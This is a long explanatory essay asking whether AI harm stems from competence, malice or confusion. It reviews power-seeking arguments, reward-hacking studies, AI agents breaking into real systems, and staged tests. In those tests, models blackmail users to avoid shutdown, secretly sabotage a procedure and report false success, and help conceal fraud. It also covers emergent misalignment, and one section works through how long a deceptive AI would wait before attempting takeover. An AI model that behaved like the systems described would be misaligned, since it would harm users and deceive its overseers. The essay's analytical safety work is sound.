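Caplan's argument about capability is stronger. People who care little about one another mostly trade and obey laws, because nobody is strong enough to take everything. An indifferent system no stronger than a large company would face the same limits. The competence claim is therefore much more frightening if one system, or a group of cooperating systems, can outmatch everyone else. In 2016 Caplan said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, so progress has been at least as fast as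 he hoped, but this doesn't settle whether any system could gain such a lead.

### Most goals, or the goals that people choose?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions whether the mathematics supports the fear of power-seeking AI. He distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help with many goals, and a stronger one is that many intelligent agents would seek it. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, which is that they would seek power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity.

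Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Similarly, an AI that would find power useful wouldn't necessarily sacrifice everything else to get it.

One of his main targets is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a simplified version of their argument, switching an agent off leads to one final outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. In three-quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, the agent must stay on to get the highest reward. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the figure is 99%. In this sense, avoiding shutdown helps achieve most goals.

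Thorstad objects that designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. The count shows that a careless choice would probably go wrong, but people want to know what will happen when designers use their judgement. He also notes that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are much milder than seizing control of the world.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that it is hardly surprising if an agent that doesn't care about people treats them badly. He says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Designers could give the human region a large weight in the agent's goal, and the agent would then bring resources into that region from elsewhere. This is true, but in the toy world such an agent fills the human region with 1s, whether or not people like 1s. The designers would still have to get the content of the goal right,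 and Thorstad replies that someone has to show this is too hard for them.

He also suggests some simple fixes. An agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action morally acceptable, and ignore any action whose probability is too low. This might work well for a moderately capable system. But a more capable one might find actions that people would approve of only because they misunderstood them, and the estimate would then fail much as the count of factories did.

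Thorstad's criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks the theorems prove that catastrophe is likely. The theorems show that a certain kind of agent would have a motive, but not how likely companies are to build one. Tarsney (2025) works through the mathematics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and reaches a similar view. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it might not help much in predicting what real systems will do.

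### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

Thorstad also thinks these models describe a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so a superintelligence would surely know that people don't want it to turn them into paperclips.

A superintelligent system would probably know what people want, but it could know this without having the goal of providing it. A skilled con artist understands a victim's hopes and fears well and uses that understanding to take the victim's money. Manipulating people also requires understanding them, so better understanding makes a system more capable whatever its goal is.

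Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Yudkowsky denies this in his list of premises for Caplan. Even if the internalists are right, a system could predict that people will call an act wrong without judging it wrong itself, just as an atheist can predict which foods a religion forbids.

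In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who teach an AI what to value by showing it pictures of happy, smiling people. The AI makes people smile, and everything seems fine until it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. A better version of the objection is that a language model trained on a large part of human writing can already distinguish a microscopic smiley face from a happy person. Its developers therefore don't have to define happiness from scratch, and can try to make the system act on the concept it has learned.

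This makes the researchers' mistake easier to avoid, but it doesn't guarantee that training will give the system a goal based on the right concept. If people reward a system whenever its work looks good to them, "do what people want" and "do what people will approve of" fit the training almost equally well. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the system can get approval for something people wouldn't want if they understood it. Both sides can therefore accept that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and still disagree about which goals training tends to produce.

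### Indifferent, but still an opponent

Indifference and hatred led to the same result in the town, but they often lead to different ones. Suppose the last five units of parkland are on a rocky hillside, and building there would use up more factory land than it created. An indifferent planner would stop at 95 units of factories and 5 of parks, with a true value of 12.0. A planner that hated parks would build there anyway. If clearing the hillside used up six units of existing factory land, the town would end up with 94 units of factories and no parks, with a true value of 9.7.

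In RAND's scenarios, some isolated people survive. A system that hated people would have a reason to hunt down the last few thousand, while an indifferent one might leave them alone unless it needed their land or saw them as a threat. A malevolent system could also do things that an indifferent one would not, such as keeping people alive to hurt them. Marklund and colleagues argue mathematically that, in typical cases, an agent that tries to make things as bad as possible for people does far more harm than one that pursues an arbitrary goal.

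People also have more ways to deal with an indifferent system than with a malicious one. They could offer it something it wants, or make sure it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Someone who wants to hurt people as an end in itself is much harder to bargain with.

An indifferent system could still lie, hide and fight, because it can have incentives to do so without resenting anyone. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because people who discovered its real goals would destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note a similar incentive to deceive people who might otherwise correct an AI's goals.

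How long such a system would wait depends on its chances of getting caught. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a successful takeover today and would have a 90% chance in five years. If its developers have a 5% chance of exposing it each year, waiting gives it about a 70% chance of success. If they have a 50% chance each year, waiting gives it less than 3%, so it would do better to try now, even though it would probably fail. Cooperating might be better still if honest work would get it a good part of what it wants. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how good monitoring could change what a misaligned system does as well as catch it.

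The absence of malice is only limited reassurance to people testing such a system. If the system has learned that people will retrain it when it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks they are watching, whereas a cracked bridge is just as weak during an inspection as on any other day. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell that it is being tested.

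## Do today's systems misbehave from competence, malice or confusion?

Nobody has built the powerful, indifferent planner that these arguments describe. Existing AI systems are much weaker, but they do misbehave, and researchers can rerun the same situation with one detail changed to see how the behavior changes. They can then roughly check the motive, because competence, malice and confusion should produce different results.

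If the competence claim is right, a system causes harm because the harm helps with its task, or because avoiding it would get in the way. It should stop when the harm no longer helps. A malicious system would keep hurting people even if it gained nothing. A confused system makes mistakes that serve no goal, so if it tries the same task again, it will often fail in a different way or succeed.

| Explanation | If the harm stops helping with the task | If the same situation comes up again |
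|---|---|---|
| Competence | The harm stops | The system usually does much the same thing |
| Malice | The harm continues | The system usually does much the same thing |
| Confusion | It makes no difference | The system often does something else |

Real cases can be mixtures. A system that is confused about whether a target is real may still attack it very competently.

### Scoring well without doing the task

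Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, or reward. In programming tasks, the reward usually comes from automatic tests of the finished code. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task the developers intended. For example, an agent can write a program that quits with a "success" signal before the tests have run.

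Reward hacking is when a system scores well on a stand-in for its true goal without achieving the goal. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking in long programming projects, cites a 2022 proof that almost every stand-in is vulnerable to it.

A model can cheat without breaking into anything. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (developers' reports on how they tested a model), quotes a model's notes to itself: "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". The model was measuring the same code repeatedly until it got a good number by chance.

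AI models often cheat on long tasks. They did so in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it, but the finding is unfavorable to OpenAI.

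GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR struggled to say how capable it was. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. By that count, the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time. Counting the runs with cheating as successes made the figure roughly ten times as high.

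In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) asked models to plan fixes for 20 problems in large open-source projects such as Linux. The projects' programmers had already published the real fixes. To keep the models from copying these, Gui blocked the internet and removed all later versions of the code. Nearly every model still looked for the published fixes. The models typically began with an honest attempt and, when they got stuck, searched the project's history, then its store of deleted versions, and finally the rest of the disk. They rarely did this on easy problems.

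Some of these searches may have been innocent. One of the 20 tasks was to repair a software package, and checking which packages are on the machine is a sensible first step, although Gui puts that kind of search in the most serious category. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for searching deleted versions of a project.

Training could teach models to cheat on hard problems in particular, because honest attempts at them rarely succeed. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 2% of its attempts, and the cheat works 60% of the time. On an easy problem that the model solves honestly 90% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 882 honest successes and 12 successful cheats, so cheats make up about 1% of the successes that training rewards. On a hard problem that it solves honestly only 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 49 honest successes and the same 12 cheats, so the share rises to about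 20%. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them.

Gui calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" rather than a sign of intelligence. This is compatible with the competence claim, which doesn't require the system to be clever about everything. A model that has learned to get a good score in any way available can do damage without ill will if one of those ways involves somebody else's property.

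### The same habit on the real internet

METR's investigators concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to fool a scorer. Anthropic at first attributed break-ins by its own models mostly to confusion, because the models often wrote that they believed they were in a simulation.

Anthropic has since partly withdrawn that explanation. It found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It now blames the models' "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and their "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could hurt someone.

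The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from Claude Mythos 5, the model that published malicious software. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in its attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single pieces of evidence to copies of the model that knew nothing about the attack. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

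Mythos 5's mistakes about whether a target was real favoured continuing, which suggests that its pursuit of the task was distorting its judgement. Honest mistakes should sometimes have made it too cautious. People show the same bias when they don't look very hard for reasons against something they want to do.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. If it had wanted to hurt the company, a lack of permission would probably have made little difference.

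The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so the company thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Newer models do better in a simulation of these events. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models always said that the environment was simulated before they did any harm, and this time they were right, so the test can't show how they would behave towards a real company.

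Even after this closer look, Anthropic says it found no sign that any of its models had a goal beyond the assigned task, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic also concedes that it drew too strong a conclusion about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to every study in which researchers read a model's reasoning to learn why it acted, including METR's study of the July attack.

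System cards are of limited help here. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls it the company's most aligned model yet, as measured by an automated audit of its behaviour. But Anthropic's audits had missed the problems in Mythos 5, because no test had combined mixed signals about whether the internet was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### Staged dilemmas

Researchers can also invent situations in which a model has a reason to misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) revisit the best-known study of this kind, "Agentic Misalignment", which they published with Anthropic in 2025. In the 2025 study, they gave models from several companies fictional jobs with access to tools, and some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported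 much better behaviour from its models in the blackmail tests.

The blackmail in that story was a way to avoid being shut down, as the theory of instrumental goals would predict. A malicious model would have had a reason to expose the user's secret even after the threat had worked.

The obvious objection to such tests is that they are contrived. An author can write a story in which blackmail is the natural next scene, and a model trained on stories may simply continue it. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this about their new scenarios. They looked for failures and adjusted the details to suit the models they were testing, so a low failure rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version in which it would fail.

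In one new scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works for a fictional research team that plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini reads old messages in which it objected that the procedure would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader overruled it. In the main example, Gemini reasons that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it. It secretly replaces a file so that the procedure will do nothing, reports success, and admits what it did only when the leader asks directly.

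Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. The 11 other models interfered secretly in one of 220 runs, although several often blocked the work openly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

Gemini overrode its employers for what it treated as a moral reason, which doesn't look like cruelty or a side effect of the assigned task. It was still misaligned, and people who hadn't agreed to its goal would have had to live with the consequences. However, the researchers had written the moral objection into Gemini's past. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, so it may have been playing the role set up by the scenario.

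In another scenario, the malice comes from the user. A founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to email the investors, and the company's files show that he has paid himself $35,000. The model sends misleading notices, drafts a reply that leaves out the payment, and deletes the line that records it. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite board minutes. In another run, GPT-5.5 passes information from his laptop to a lawyer and warns the investors after he has told it to stop.

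The same model helped with the fraud in one run and exposed it in another. It seems to have no consistent way of responding when its user is committing a crime, and neither run suggests a stable goal of hurting or protecting investors.

Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, involving an agent called MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer rejected its code from a public software project, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A spiteful person might have written the same post, but an agent whose only goal was to get its code accepted would have had no reason to continue once the volunteer gave in.

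### Training that brings out a villain

The best evidence for malice is emergent misalignment. When researchers give a well-behaved model extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, it begins to misbehave in unrelated areas too. For example, a model given extra training only in writing bad code might start giving cruel answers to personal questions, even though cruelty would not help it write that code.

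The leading explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to continue all sorts of writing, including dialogue by villains. Later training teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can still play a villain. If the model is then rewarded for bad behaviour, a simple way to fit the new examples is to play the sort of character who behaves that way, and such a character behaves badly in other situations too.

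*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for such a character inside a model. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Strengthening one feature pushed the model towards misalignment more than strengthening any other did. The text that activated this feature most consisted of quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

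Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four openly available models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

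The 62% is the highest rate the researchers could produce by directly adjusting a model's internals, so it isn't an estimate of how often models become malicious by accident. But the experiment does support the explanation, because the adjustments both caused the bad behaviour and removed it, which wouldn't happen if they were changing a mere by-product of that behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow training was broad but varied from question to question. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before that training, so the training seems to build on existing tendencies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether a model also gets worse at keeping its characters distinct and stable. If so, part of what looks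 like malice would be a kind of confusion. The paper proposes experiments to distinguish the two.

#### From cheating to wider misconduct

Emergent misalignment may occur even when nobody deliberately trains a model on bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack during realistic training also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. If that is right, a developer could accidentally make a model misaligned by training it on programming tasks with sloppy tests.

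Golechha, Black and Bloom work at AISI, which had no access to Claude's internals or Anthropic's training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models. They gave the models programming problems with three ways to cheat the tests. In one version, they told the models about these tricks and asked them not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing the tricks. For comparison, they gave models the same training with the tricks disabled.

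Many of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct was uneven. The table gives results for the models that learned to cheat after reading the invented documents. The average covers six tests, and the last column uses questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues.

| Model and run | Average misaligned | Framing a colleague | Betley's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
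| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 2.7% |

The increase over the comparison models was clear for Olmo 32B but less certain for Olmo 7B, because that model had drifted a little towards misalignment even without cheating. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned when the researchers accidentally combined both versions of the experiment.

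Framing a colleague accounts for most of the averages. Framing someone usually shifts blame away from whoever does it, so a selfish system would have a reason to do it, whereas a model gains nothing by giving a nasty answer to a question. The pattern is more consistent with a model that has learned to protect its score than with one that has learned to hate people. The tests also differ in other ways, so this is only a hint.

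Another result fits the explanation about characters better. Two of the four models became more misaligned from training on documents about cheating, before they had a chance to cheat. Anthropic hadn't found this in its own model.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. When they penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, it still learned to cheat, but its reasoning often described solving the problem honestly. Someone who read only that reasoning would have missed the cheating and misjudged the motive.

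### Does it matter if the malice is an act?

An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't poison people offstage, and it seems wrong to call a language model malicious if it is only playing a villain. Searle would add that a machine without consciousness can't be malicious anyway.

But the actor has wishes outside the play that overrule the script, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a language model. The helpful assistant is also a character that training has taught the model to play, and people don't usually treat its help as fake for that reason. If a model playing a villain has access to a company's email, it can send real messages that cost someone their savings, whether or not it has a true self beneath the character.

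Under the definition used here, a system has the goal of hurting people, and is malevolent, if its behaviour reliably steers towards hurting them even when this serves no other purpose. It doesn't matter whether the system has feelings. Reliability is hard to establish, because a system that answers some questions like a villain but not others doesn't reliably steer towards anything. A better test would be whether the system gives up something it otherwise pursues, such as its reward, to hurt someone, and whether it still does so hours later in a different task.

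Whether a system is playing a character or pursuing a lasting goal matters a lot for predicting and preventing harm. A system may stop playing a character when the context changes, which makes a long secret plan less likely, and adjusting one feature may be enough to end the behavior. A lasting goal would persist across contexts, and the system would have a reason to protect it from people trying to remove it. But a system playing a villain might do cruel things because villains in stories do them, while an indifferent system would have no reason to.

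### A hot mess

Perhaps these systems aren't pursuing much of anything when they fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from steadily doing the wrong thing and how much from doing different things each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

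Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose an AI system should keep a room at 20 °C, and we look at two attempts.

| Results of two attempts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
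|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23° and 23° | 23° | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 21° and 25° | 23° | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 17° and 23° | 20° | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The first and last systems have the same total error, but the first behaves as if it were aiming for 23° and the last as if it had a loose wire.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They used tasks that included programming and questions about science and safety, and generally ran each at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

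Larger models gave mixed results. In the Qwen3 family, bigger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter result was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

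Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, incoherence is 80%. Averaging eight independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.5 and the incoherence to 33%. This works better for answering questions than for acting in the world, because an agent that has deleted a database can't undo that with seven more attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Such an accident could kill many people, but a system this easily distracted would be less likely to complete a takeover, which requires many steps toward the same goal. If a system had a 5% chance of losing track of its goal at each of 20 steps and never recovered,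 it would finish only about 36% of the time.

#### What critics said

Critics objected that this measure has little to do with whether a system pursues goals. It compares results across separate attempts at one task, and a system can vary those results on purpose. A good poker player, for example, bluffs unpredictably while still trying to win.

The measure can also make a safer system look more confused. Suppose the right number of attacks on real companies is zero, and score each run 1 if the model attacks and 0 if it doesn't. A model that attacks in 80% of runs has a bias² of 0.64 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 20%. If it attacks in 30% of runs, the bias² is 0.09, the variance is 0.21, and the incoherence rises to 70%. Anthropic measured these rates for Mythos 5 and its successors. The newer models attack less often, but their higher incoherence doesn't show that they are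 any less purposeful when they do. This effect doesn't explain the finding about long reasoning, because harder tasks bring more failures, which would by themselves lower incoherence.

Another objection is that longer attempts may produce more scattered answers because of the question, not because length itself causes confusion. On some questions, a long argument can make several wrong answers look plausible, while a short one can do this for only one or two.

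Critics also pointed out that developers are working hard to keep agents on task for longer, because an agent that can't stay on task isn't worth much as a remote worker. Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in mid-2025. Hägele and colleagues can reply that better models still make mistakes, and that they are studying what kind of mistakes remain. But even if nearly all of a superintelligence's mistakes were random, they could be rare enough for it to carry out a long plan.

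Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit themselves, which is that their tasks had clear right answers, so a model had little opportunity to score well while failing at what people wanted. Where developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models should get better at pursuing it. The researchers worry that this kind of bias would then make up most of the error, because other kinds shrink as models improve. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

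The attack on Hugging Face looks like this kind of case, because hundreds of merely confused agents wouldn't have converged on the same company.

### What is left of the competence claim

Evidence from real break-ins strongly supports the claim that AI systems can do serious harm without hating anyone, so the claim no longer depends on thought experiments about ants or paperclips. The agents in those break-ins were trying to finish a test. The best evidence that they didn't intend damage is that some of them acted differently when they saw clues about whether they had permission or whether the systems were real.

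The agents were skilled at breaking into computers but bad at judging what anyone wanted from them. The ones that attacked Hugging Face already had the answers they needed, so better judgement would have prevented the attack. Competence explains how far the harm spread, since a weaker model couldn't have got its software onto 15 strangers' systems, but it only partly explains why the harm began. The agents also persisted too narrowly with their tasks and misread what people wanted in convenient ways. Newer models misbehave less often, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training.

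Hawking and Tegmark were right that a machine can be dangerous without malevolence, but the second half of the slogan, that the danger isn't malevolence, is too strong if it means malevolence can't happen. They wrote before anyone had trained a machine on most of the world's stories, and one narrow kind of training can now bring out a character that behaves spitefully for no gain. So far, this character has appeared inconsistently and been fairly easy to suppress, which makes it a smaller worry than reward hacking.

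A superintelligence that wanted long-term power would need a goal that lasts from one task to the next. That kind of goal matters most to a takeover, and the evidence for it is thinnest. In the real incidents, the agent's goals came from its current task and ended with it, and Anthropic found none that extended further. Outside staged scenarios such as the blackmail tests, researchers have little evidence about whether ordinary training produces lasting goals.

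## Does the picture of the robot villain mislead people?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies and, as far as anyone can tell, no grudge against the company. A picture of an angry, armed robot would have been wrong on both points. People have complained about such pictures since at least 2014, but for different reasons, so an editor could easily fix one problem and leave the others.

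Some worry that the picture makes a serious argument look silly. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, skluug (2022) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said on a 2021 podcast that films about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone who thinks of them will find the idea ridiculous. skluug also quotes Yudkowsky, who told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists for putting the Terminator on every article.

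On the Future of Life Institute page, Tegmark complains that the picture directs attention to robots and hatred, when people should worry about networks and goals. Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, from 2016, similarly argues that a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would find a plague far more efficient than androids with machine guns. This mistake could be dangerous, because someone watching for an angry robot may relax when a system is polite and has no body. That person would have found little to worry about in the reasoning of the July agents.

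Researchers concerned with present harms object to any story in which machines take over, with or without robots. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* complains that such stories can make today's problems look like "mere short-term issues". *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make their scenarios easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean those scenarios pose the greatest risk. Removing the robot from the story doesn't answer this complaint, and could even make the problem worse, since a more respectable story may attract more attention.

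The journalist Erik Sofge attacked the press in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute had just published a mild open letter about research priorities, and some outlets had reported it as a warning of doom. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Sofge that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that might achieve their goals in dramatically unexpected ways.

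Tegmark wanted people to stop picturing killer robots so that they would take superintelligence seriously, while Sofge thought they already took it too seriously. Sofge later had to add that Elon Musk was giving $10 million for research through the institute, and that he himself had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they were less wrong about the people behind it than Sofge had thought. Selman's own worry describes what the July agents later did.

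### Why stories give the machine a body

The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on workshops with more than 150 experts, traces intelligent machines back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has attendants made of gold. In other legends, he also made Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled Crete's shores and threw stones at pirates.

The Royal Society suggests several reasons why these machines look like people. Humans think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they give other intelligent beings a human shape. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need characters that actors can play. In newspapers, journalists in a hurry use familiar stock pictures, and many British outlets choose the Terminator for articles about AI safety. The best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy and friendly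 blue robot cat. Malice therefore seems to vary more between cultures than the humanlike body does.

None of these reasons concerns how AI works. Fiction also offers much more than the villain. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge, sorts the ideas in 300 works into four hopes and four matching fears. A machine uprising is only one of the fears. The others are that people will lose their identity, become redundant at work, or stop needing one another.

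### What people fear

Films reach a lot of people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% had seen none of several films about AI. But people can watch a film without believing it, and the 58% figure doesn't separate films from television and social media.

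Cave, Coughlan and Dihal looked at beliefs more directly in *Scary Robots*. They surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible description and 25% mentioned robots. In their summary, they write that this quarter "thought it meant robots", which slightly overstates the answers, since a person can mention robots without thinking that all AI has a body. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

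The survey then asked about the eight hopes and fears. It described the uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which concerned 45% of respondents and excited 7%. About 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. The description doesn't mention robots or hatred, so a large share of the public was already worried about something close to Tegmark's claim. Slightly more people, 51%, were concerned that humans would rely too much on machines and lose their place in jobs and relationships.

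Cave and colleagues suggest that imagining AI with a body might make people worry about killer robots and overlook biased algorithms, but their survey didn't test this. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising (39% versus 47%), which counts slightly against the idea. The difference surprised the researchers because British tabloids often print Terminator pictures.

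More recent British surveys show people worrying mostly about ordinary things. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 57% expect AI to cause widespread unemployment, and Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports that only 7% expect society to share the economic gains fairly. According to NatCen, concern about using AI to decide who gets welfare payments rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25, and 72% of adults support laws to regulate AI. These questions were about work and public services, so they don't measure how many people fear a takeover, but the answers show that years of robot pictures haven't stopped people from worrying about jobs and benefits.

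Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. In tests with 1,063 people, they found support for messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, removing the robot villain would make the argument for extinction risk less embarrassing but wouldn't do much more to move the public to act.

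None of these studies showed people the same article with and without a robot picture, which would be the most direct test of whether the picture misleads.

### Does Skynet hate anybody?

skluug's blog post defends the comparison that Piper and Yudkowsky dislike. Its main argument is that critics have misremembered the film. Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator*, doesn't hate humanity. In the first film, it decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. This is the theory of instrumental goals with explosions. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, likewise turns on the crew because they talk about shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Some fictional machines do hate people,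 but the most famous one isn't among them.

skluug also thinks that denying the likeness backfires. If a researcher says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the researcher is hiding something. Even if the denial did work, it would be dishonest to deny a real resemblance just because it is embarrassing.

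Matthew Yglesias, who interviewed Piper on that podcast, agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He separates Skynet from the androids. The films spend most of their running time on an android with a shotgun, but the AI risk is in the nuclear war that happens offscreen. It therefore doesn't matter whether a computer can control a body, since it obviously could fire a missile. He also likes the third film's suggestion that blowing up one laboratory only delays Skynet, because rival armies would keep building such systems.

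Although skluug defends the film's plot convincingly, that defence doesn't answer Tegmark's criticism of the newspaper pictures, which show the android because Skynet has no face to photograph.

Even the plot is a poor illustration of the claim that an internet connection would be enough, because the armed forces put Skynet in charge of their weapons from the start. The story is much closer to Karnofsky's expectation that people will hand power to AI.

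The films also make the war look winnable. People survive, organise and fight back with guns, and the machines never do anything especially clever. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, told Gizmodo that a story would be boring if an AI that felt no joy or hate removed everyone without meeting resistance. skluug concedes that a real superintelligence might be "worse than Terminator". A viewer could conclude that people would notice the danger and have time to organise. That might be true if the system were slightly better than humans, but badly wrong if it were far ahead of them.

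Fictional androids are less absurd than the critics suggest, since an AI trying to outlast humanity would eventually need robots.

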